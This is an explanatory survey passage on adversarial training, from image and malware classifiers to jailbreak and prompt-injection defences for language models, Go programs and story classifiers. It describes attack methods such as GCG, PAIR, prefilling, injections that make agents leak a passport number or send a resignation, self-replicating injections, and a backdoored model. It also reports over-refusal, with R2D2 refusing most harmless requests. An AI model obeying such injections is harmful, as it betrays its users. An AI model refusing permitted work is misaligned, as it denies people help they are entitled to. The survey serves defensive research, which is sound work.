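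Other remedies change the training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) attacks the weights as well as the images, so that training favours weights that still work after small changes. It reached 56.2% with the same architecture as the TRADES entry and no extra data. Many recent methods also use a running average of the weights from successive updates. A developer with a good enough image generator can avoid repeating images. Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images in their scaling experiments for a network to see each one only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise them.

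Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, give a theoretical reason why the problem might be worse under attack. They derive an upper bound on the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Part of the bound grows with the number of training steps and the perturbation budget, and adding training images does not remove it. The growth with training steps is consistent with the benefit of stopping early. But an upper bound only limits how large the difference can be, so it doesn't establish that the difference grows this way in real networks.

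### When robustness does not carry over

Robustness to changes outside the benchmark's threat model can be higher or lower than the benchmark figure, and it is hard to predict which.

Adversarial training also helps classifiers withstand random noise. *PRBench* measures the probability that a model's answer stays correct under random changes to its input, using 229 models trained on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training raised this probability more than methods designed to raise it did, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy. Training against the worst change evidently helps with typical changes too, but training on random changes gives much less protection against the worst one.

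Wang and colleagues report that networks trained against L∞ attacks are usually less robust to L2 attacks than networks trained against L2 attacks, and that robustness drops sharply when the training and test norms differ. One response is to train against several norms. In one version of their method, three copies of the network train on clean images, L∞ attacks and L2 attacks respectively.

Adding more kinds of attack makes the test even harder. Talluri cites MultiRobustBench, which ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Average robustness had improved, but accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. This worst-case measure is severe because one strong attack can give a model a low score.

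Robust models also handle some natural changes worse than ordinary models do. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and three L∞-robust ones on 1,000 images with dense artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the robust ones 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

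Fog is an extreme example. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. One L∞-robust model scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network, though the robust model also had extra training images. On ImageNet, however, an L∞-robust model scored 36.1% and an ordinary network 39.5%. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that, on larger images, adversarial fine-tuning made networks generalise better to structural changes but not to changes in colour.

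### Two attacks on a malware detector

Malware is a better test of whether robustness carries over, because realistic attacks are very different from small changes to every pixel. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a detector that converts a Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. New kinds of malware appear constantly, so the detector retrains every month on a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones.

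The researchers attacked the detector in two ways. The first attack, PGD, had full access to the detector and slightly changed every pixel of the program's image. Changing a real program this way would normally break it, so PGD measures a weakness of the detector more than it imitates a malware author. The second attack, MalGuise, rewrites the program itself while keeping the malware working. It redirects some of the program's internal calls through a new section of instructions that have no effect, after which execution returns to the original code. MalGuise uses only the detector's score to search for the combination of edits that lowers it most.

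Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the detector on either PGD or MalGuise attacks and tested each version against both. PGD training generated new attacks for every batch. MalGuise is too slow for that, so they ran it once against the original detector and trained on the attacks that succeeded. The table gives averages over five monthly updates and three settings of the detector's false-alarm rate. The attack success rate is the share of malware samples that escaped detection after the attack, counting only samples that every version had detected beforehand.

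| Training | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise on new programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise on old and new programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on either attack protected the detector against that attack. However, training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Across six versions of PGD training, MalGuise's success rate ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector.

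Robustness did not carry over well even from smaller to larger PGD perturbations. The detector trained at 2/255 missed 3.2% of malware attacked at that budget, but 75.9% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 prevented most of these misses but lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by about 13 percentage points.

A poor choice of training examples can badly harm a detector, as the last row of the table shows. Attacking the old programs as well as the new ones reduced MalGuise's success by only two more points, yet the detector then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours, compared with 0.76 hours when the researchers attacked only the new programs. They suggest that MalGuise's edits are so specific to each program that the detector learned little about new programs from the altered old ones.

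The evidence on MalGuise is weaker than the evidence on PGD, which succeeded 100% of the time after MalGuise training. MalGuise rarely succeeded even against the undefended detector, so training could lower its success rate only slightly. Against a different type of detector, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Its success rate also varied widely from month to month. The test used only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, sometimes fewer than 100 samples, and these were probably the easiest to recognise.

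Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat. They suggest running two detectors, one trained against each attack, and raising an alarm if either detects malware. An attacker would then have to fool both at once. They have not tested this, and a second detector could add false alarms.

Results from one detector and two very different attacks can't rule out that some form of training would protect against a wider range of attacks. Adversarial training sometimes helps against changes it never used, such as random noise. But its objective covers only the set of changes S that the developer chose, so any protection beyond that set is a side effect. A malware author can choose a different kind of change, and the developer can't tell from a high score under the original threat model whether the detector will catch it.

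## What have language models and agents gained and lost?

Adversarial training has made language models much more resistant to the kinds of attack they trained on. It has helped less against fluent attacks that someone rewrites after each refusal, and it has often made models refuse harmless requests. Companies now run the loop on products such as browser agents, even though attacks on text take far more computation to find than attacks on images.

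### Why attacks on text cost more

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with a different one. The attacker can use the gradient to guess which replacements might help, but then has to try them. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

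The best-known attack of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping tokens in that string to make a harmful answer more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that one attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, attacking a batch of 128 prompts for a single training update would take about 43 hours of chip time.

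No norm limits how a jailbreak can change a prompt, so developers also have to choose a family of attacks to train against as a proxy for the rest, and a real attacker can use a different one.

### R2D2

R2D2 was the first method to run the loop on a language model and improve its robustness to several kinds of attack. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it together with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Jain and colleagues had earlier trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and updates them as the model changes:

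1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

GCG starts from the version of each prompt already in the pool, which avoids most of the computation of a full attack. Training for 500 updates still took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller against attacks that did not resemble GCG.

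*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later compared the R2D2 model with a version of Mistral-7B that had only ordinary refusal training. The table gives attack success rates for some of the paper's ten tests. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after reading the target's replies. TAP is similar but explores several rewrites at once. The TAP prompts used in this comparison came from attacks on another model. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer.

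| Attack | Refusal-trained Mistral | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% |

GCG's success rate fell by 81 points and PAIR's by less than 10. The protection was therefore mostly against the token strings used in training and extended much less to fluent requests.

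R2D2 also scored lower than Mistral on MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation out of 10. It is unclear how much of this loss came from adversarial training. Zou and colleagues report 6.00 for R2D2 and 7.60 for Mistral, while Mazeika and colleagues report 6.0 and 6.5 for what appears to be the same pair of models. R2D2 also started from Mistral's base version and learned to chat from example conversations alone, so adversarial training was not the only difference between the two models.

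### Attacking embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attacker can use the same gradient steps as on an image. The altered vectors usually match no real token, so nobody could type them as text. Training against these attacks is useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to real text.

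Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this with a method called CAT. For a harmful prompt x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ, the attack looks for the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = argmax_(δ∈S) log f(ŷ | x + δ)

Here f gives the probability of an answer, and S limits how far each token's embedding may move. The weights then change to minimise

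−log f(y | x + δ*) + log f(ŷ | x + δ*) − log f(y_u | x_u)

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves ordinary ability by training on harmless conversations, with prompts x_u and answers y_u. In adversarial training on images, the attack usually lowers the probability of the right label, whereas this attack aims at one particular bad answer.

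A variant called CAPO doesn't need harmless conversations in its training data. It measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did, and pushes that difference towards a fixed target. Training doesn't reward going beyond the target, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

Each CAT or CAPO attack takes ten gradient steps, or 20 passes through the model, while an R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO over the whole of training. The real difference was probably smaller, because they assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500.

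The trained models were tested on 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones with similar phrasing. AutoDAN, one of the attacks in the table, uses a genetic algorithm to search for fluent jailbreaks.

| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
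| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B with embedding attacks | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to text attacks, though unevenly. PAIR still succeeded on more than three-quarters of requests against Mistral-7B trained with CAT. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks in the table, but a fourth, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, succeeded 17.5% of the time. Zephyr-7B trained with embedding attacks lost slightly more on MT-Bench than R2D2 did.

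The attacks used in training seem to have produced the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the small model Gemma with CAPO's objective but without attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with a fall from 70% to 17.5% when they included attacks. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because an embedding attack of unlimited size still broke every model. This also shows that the protection depends on attacks being limited in size.

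*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the transfer from embeddings to text. It bounds the error of a simplified, linear transformer under attacks on its original input, and the bound shrinks as the embedding budget used in training grows. Real language models are not linear, so this supports the experiments without predicting how robust a given model will be. A practical response to the uneven transfer is to train with both embedding and text attacks, as *MixAT* (2025) does. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

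### Attacking hidden activations

A developer can also attack the activations deeper inside a model. Later layers tend to represent text more abstractly, so one change there might stand in for many different prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns the prompt x into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into an answer. Training solves

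min_θ Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y), where δ* = argmin_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The attack finds the change δ*, within an L2 budget, that makes the harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible. The model is then trained to give the safe answer y despite that change. In practice, the attack targeted four evenly spaced layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens.

Casper and colleagues earlier used an untargeted version, in which the attack only pushes the model away from the good answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it did about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

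They applied their method to Llama-3-8B together with refusal training and embedding attacks:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

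The gains came with little loss of ordinary ability. The last column combines two kinds of attack, so the table doesn't show what the latent attacks added. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the combination with and without latent attacks on Llama-2-7B. Adding them improved average robustness and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%.

R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes through the model as this training, but only about 36 times as many hours of chip time. Counting passes exaggerates the difference because GCG, the attack R2D2 trains against, can test many candidate strings in parallel.

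Sheshadri and colleagues found some working jailbreaks by hand, so the low success rates don't mean that the model was secure. They do describe it as relatively hard to break. Their automated judge also made mistakes, and may have inflated the success rates by marking some harmless answers as successful attacks.

Latent attacks may also help remove backdoors, which ordinary adversarial training can strengthen. Hubinger and colleagues found this in a model they had built to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. A search over prompts may never find the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that attacking activations helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, since the attack can search for the harmful behaviour directly.

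### Refusing harmless requests

The usual side effect of adversarial training for chatbots is over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it should answer. This is likely because every attacked prompt in the training data is harmful and paired with a refusal, so a model can lower its loss by refusing anything that resembles those prompts.

R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests in the test by Xhonneux and colleagues. Most harmful prompts in its training data were short commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. This made it less useful and less safe, because it refused "Tell me a story" and a similar command asking for bomb-making instructions, but answered both when the user asked politely.

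Standard benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless questions. Researchers usually run MMLU, a set of exam questions, without the formatting that a chatbot adds to each message. R2D2 scored 61.7% that way, slightly above Zephyr-7B's 60.3%. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the chat formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. Zephyr-7B refused 217 after they trained it with their own method, although other models refused 20 or fewer.

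Developers can limit over-refusal by also training on harmless requests, which Mazeika and colleagues found necessary to keep the model from refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the term penalising harmful answers tended to dominate CAT's training, and that models stopped answering ordinary requests when training pushed this term very far. They therefore sharply reduced the term's effect beyond a set level.

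Training the attacker and defender together may help too. In *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025), the two improve by playing against each other. The defender became more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker, and letting both reason privately before they wrote reduced over-refusals. In theory, the method guarantees safe answers if the game reaches an equilibrium, but Balcan and colleagues showed that such games may never converge.

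### How companies run the loop

Google DeepMind built training data to teach its language model Gemini 2.5 to ignore indirect prompt injections and still finish the user's task. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
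2. Use automated attackers to write injections that make the model leak the information.
3. Generate safe responses to the successful injections, keeping only those in which the model carries out the user's request.

The company fine-tuned Gemini on these examples and used reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues then attacked the finished model again, with injections designed to make it send a user's passport number to the attacker by email or through a calendar event. Training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

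| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. Beam search, which adds strings of random tokens, almost stopped working. TAP and the actor-critic attack, which write ordinary language, still succeeded often. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability kept these attacks' success rates high, since models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

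Gemini 2.5 would have seemed much less vulnerable if it had been tested only with old attacks, and not with new ones developed against it. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Gemini 2.5's developers report no noticeable loss of ability from adversarial training, and the model matched other leading models on a public chatbot leaderboard. But they don't compare it with a version trained without adversarial training, so they could have missed a small loss. Without that comparison, it is also hard to say how much of the gain in robustness came from the adversarial training.

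Adding a warning after the untrusted data, which doesn't change the weights, helped more in the worst case. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, and it cut TAP's success on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no such adversarial training, so the warning probably accounts for most of the drop. It could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues recommend several layers of defence and don't expect training alone to solve the problem.

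OpenAI runs a similar loop on the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent before committing to it, and can read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one case, it planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company gave no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, and wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

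In July 2026, OpenAI announced a stronger attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026), trained by self-play partly because the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. According to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, the attacker succeeded at prompt injection 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human testers. Training GPT-5.6 against it reduced failures on the hardest benchmark by a factor of six, and GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The last figure measures resistance to the attacker used in training and is weak evidence of resistance to unseen attacks. People still had to test attacks that use images or span several messages.

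In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents in a simulation pasted the injection into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. The company saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to continue the loop by training future models against the behaviour.

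### What still gets through

Company reports rarely allow comparisons between models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using attacks that had no access to the weights. A response counted as a successful jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

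| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a role-play template, had almost stopped working on the two models tested against them. Attacks that rewrite the request in response to the model's replies worked quickly and far more often. TAP, one of these attacks, had about half of its successes against the two Fable models at the first of its three steps.

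Smaller models may still be vulnerable to disguises. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Disguised requests led to at least partly harmful answers 62.3% of the time, though their judge rated only 7.1% of answers fully harmful. They haven't validated the judge, and an early human check found much lower rates of harm, so the contrast with Anthropic's models is uncertain.

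Fable 5.1 was the newest of Franco's three models and the least robust on the combined measure. Part of the difference comes from how often each model replied. Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a response, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 therefore did best against TAP mostly because it replied less often. Not replying was appropriate for these requests, but Franco did not test whether the models also left harmless ones unanswered.

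The same adjustment left the gap in persuasion almost unchanged, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, so Fable 5.1 does seem easier to persuade. But Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and a stronger attacker could explain part of the increase. Opus 4.8 also comes out worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges' votes are enough.

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion attacks on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%, while TAP's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A better attacker would not explain why Fable 5.1 improved in areas such as child safety.

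## Does the loop ever run out of failures?

Researchers have proved that the loop of attack and retraining eventually finishes for some very simple models, but nobody seems to have proved this for deep networks. In two long experiments, one on a Go program and one on a text classifier, new attacks were still succeeding when the researchers stopped. Even if the loop stops finding failures, some may remain, because an attack can miss them.

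### The loop as a growing list of constraints

The min-max objective lowers an average loss, so it sets no point at which training is finished. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a stricter version of the loop. It requires the network to satisfy a stated property on every input the property covers:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

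Here θ denotes the weights, f(θ, x) is the network's output, and J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task. X is the set of inputs the property covers. The function s is zero or more when the output is acceptable and negative otherwise. For adversarial robustness, X contains every input within ε of a given image, and s can be the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

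X contains infinitely many inputs, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The loop replaces them with a finite list of counterexamples, which starts empty and grows by one in each round. With N counterexamples on the list, a round has two steps and a test:

1. Remove the known failures: θ_N = argmin_θ J(θ) subject to s(f(θ, xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N
2. Search for the worst remaining one: x_(N+1) = argmin_(x∈X) s(f(θ_N, x))
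3. Stop if s(f(θ_N, x_(N+1))) ≥ 0. Otherwise, add x_(N+1) to the list and repeat.

If the worst input in X passes the test, every other input passes too. θ_N is then also the solution with the lowest J, because it minimizes J under fewer constraints and adding the rest can't lower the minimum. If the solver finds only local minima, θ_N is a local minimum too. This guarantee applies only if the loop stops.

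### When the loop is certain to stop

The output of a linear model changes at a constant rate in each direction, so if X is a box, a worst input always lies at one of its corners. The model has to handle every corner already on the list correctly, so each round must find a new corner or stop, and a box has only finitely many corners. Boetius and colleagues use this argument to prove that the loop terminates for linear regression, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, w·x + b), provided the property is also linear.

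The loop may still take impractically long to end. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

The proof also relies on the search finding the worst counterexample in each round. Suppose the model is θ − x, its output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and J is the size of θ. The solution is θ = 1. A search for the worst input finds x = 1, and retraining on it gives θ = 1 in one round. A search that accepts any counterexample might find 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, the smallest θ that fixes the listed failures equals the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

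With an unbounded input set, the loop can run forever even if it always finds the worst input. In another example from Boetius and colleagues, the property requires

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x,

and J is max(0, −θ), which favours values of θ that aren't negative. Starting from θ = 0, the property fails at x = 0. Setting θ to 1 fixes that failure, but the property now fails at x = 1. Setting θ to 2 moves the failure to x = 2, and this can continue without end. The solution is θ = −1, so every round takes the loop further from it.

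Neither argument applies to the case that matters most for adversarial training, a deep network that must resist changes within a fixed L∞ budget. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the box of allowed changes and can move when the weights change, so counting corners doesn't prove that the loop ends. The box is also bounded, so the counterexamples can't grow without limit. Boetius and colleagues left this case open, and it appears to remain so. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) guarantees termination for a method that patches neural-network controllers, which is a different problem.

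For digital images, an answer might make little practical difference. Each pixel value has 256 possible levels, and a budget of 8/255 allows at most 17 of them. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, so the loop must eventually stop if it can always fix the failures on its list. But a single CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions, so this guarantee puts no useful limit on the running time.

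### The first counterexample or the worst

Boetius and colleagues also tested whether the theoretical problem with arbitrary counterexamples matters in practice. They ran the same verifier in two modes, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that kept searching for the worst one.

One test used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is distant and slow, the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice. The researchers tried to repair 34 networks that violated this property. In the other test, they repaired a small network that classifies handwritten digits so that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel would alter its answer on 25 chosen training images. They repeated this for 50 groups of images.

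Stopping at the first counterexample was faster in most cases than searching for the worst one. Within the three-hour limit, stopping at the first repaired every network in both tests, while searching for the worst repaired about 82% of the ACAS Xu networks and 96% of the digit networks. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than the shorter loop saved. The repairs did little harm to ordinary performance. The digit networks' median accuracy stayed at about 97%, and the repaired ACAS Xu networks typically agreed with the originals on 99.6% of the inputs tested.

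No run showed signs of continuing forever. Some repairs failed for other reasons, such as running out of time. On two other sets of small networks, about a tenth of repairs failed, in some cases because retraining couldn't fix every counterexample on the list. The loop can therefore get stuck while removing failures as well as while searching for them.

An ordinary attack can speed up the loop. On the digit networks, the researchers also tried running PGD first and using the verifier only after PGD found no more failures. This was the fastest method in 70% of cases.

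### Nine rounds against a Go program

Go should be a favourable setting for adversarial training. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the game is a contest, so robustness need not conflict with ordinary skill. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

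An earlier team had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. People can easily learn to avoid this by capturing the inner group first.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like these. By December 2023, the program no longer lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained two new ones that beat it. One used a variant of the ring. The other got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, which cut the attackers' win rates from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained another ring attacker, which beat the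 updated program in 75% of games.

They also ran the loop themselves for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the new defender. Attackers could query the defender's network but couldn't see its weights.

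The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work for one data-centre chip), about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the defenders.

The table shows the results of attacks on the different versions. KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and a visit is one step of that search. It plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move. The last column compares the total computation used to train the attacker with the total used to train the defender.

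| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of defender's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
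| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker from an early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker from the original ring attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat. The last two attackers in the table had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds, and they won only 4% and 5% of games when the final defender used 4,096 visits. More training might have raised those win rates, because progress in these runs is hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth-round attacker also shows that the final defender still had weaknesses at high levels of search.

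All the attackers in the nine rounds, and both of the new ones, used some version of the ring. The versions are so similar that a person who knows how to beat one knows almost enough to beat them all, but the program had to learn to beat each one almost separately, which helps explain why nine rounds were not enough. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a Go program they built on a transformer, which is a different type of network from KataGo's and the type behind most language models. A ring attacker beat it in 78% of games.

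They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Building that collection would require much faster ways of finding varied attacks.

### Minutes per failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use the loop to make failures extremely rare. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to check a model's continuations of stories and reject any in which a character is injured.

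They attacked the classifier in three rounds. After each round, they retrained it on all the examples collected so far. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively.

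Contractors then took about twice as long to find a failure:

| Method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67), but the tool cancelled most of the gain from training. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes to fool the original one by hand.

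The remaining failures seemed milder. In small samples, the worst injury the original classifier missed was a lost hand, while the worst the final one missed was a death the text only implied. But contractors tended to write borderline cases, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures involving direct injury. The times in the table are therefore weak evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need to find a serious failure.

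Most of these failures had probably existed from the start, and in both experiments the loop seems to have been working through a large stock of them. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so retraining had not simply replaced old weaknesses with new ones. Similarly, KataGo's later attackers could usually beat its earlier defenders.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of them both before and after the three rounds. It was already very cautious, rejecting about a quarter of harmless examples. With so few misses, even a test of this size couldn't have detected a modest improvement.

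### Finding no failures and having none

A search may find no failures because none exist or because the search is too weak. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the KataGo experiment, the attackers did poorly against defenders that used 16 or more visits per move. The ninth-round attacker beat all of those earlier defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck. Anyone who had stopped the loop after one of those earlier rounds might have concluded that the program was becoming robust.

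PGD was similarly misleading on the ACAS Xu networks. Boetius and colleagues report that it generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks violated the property.

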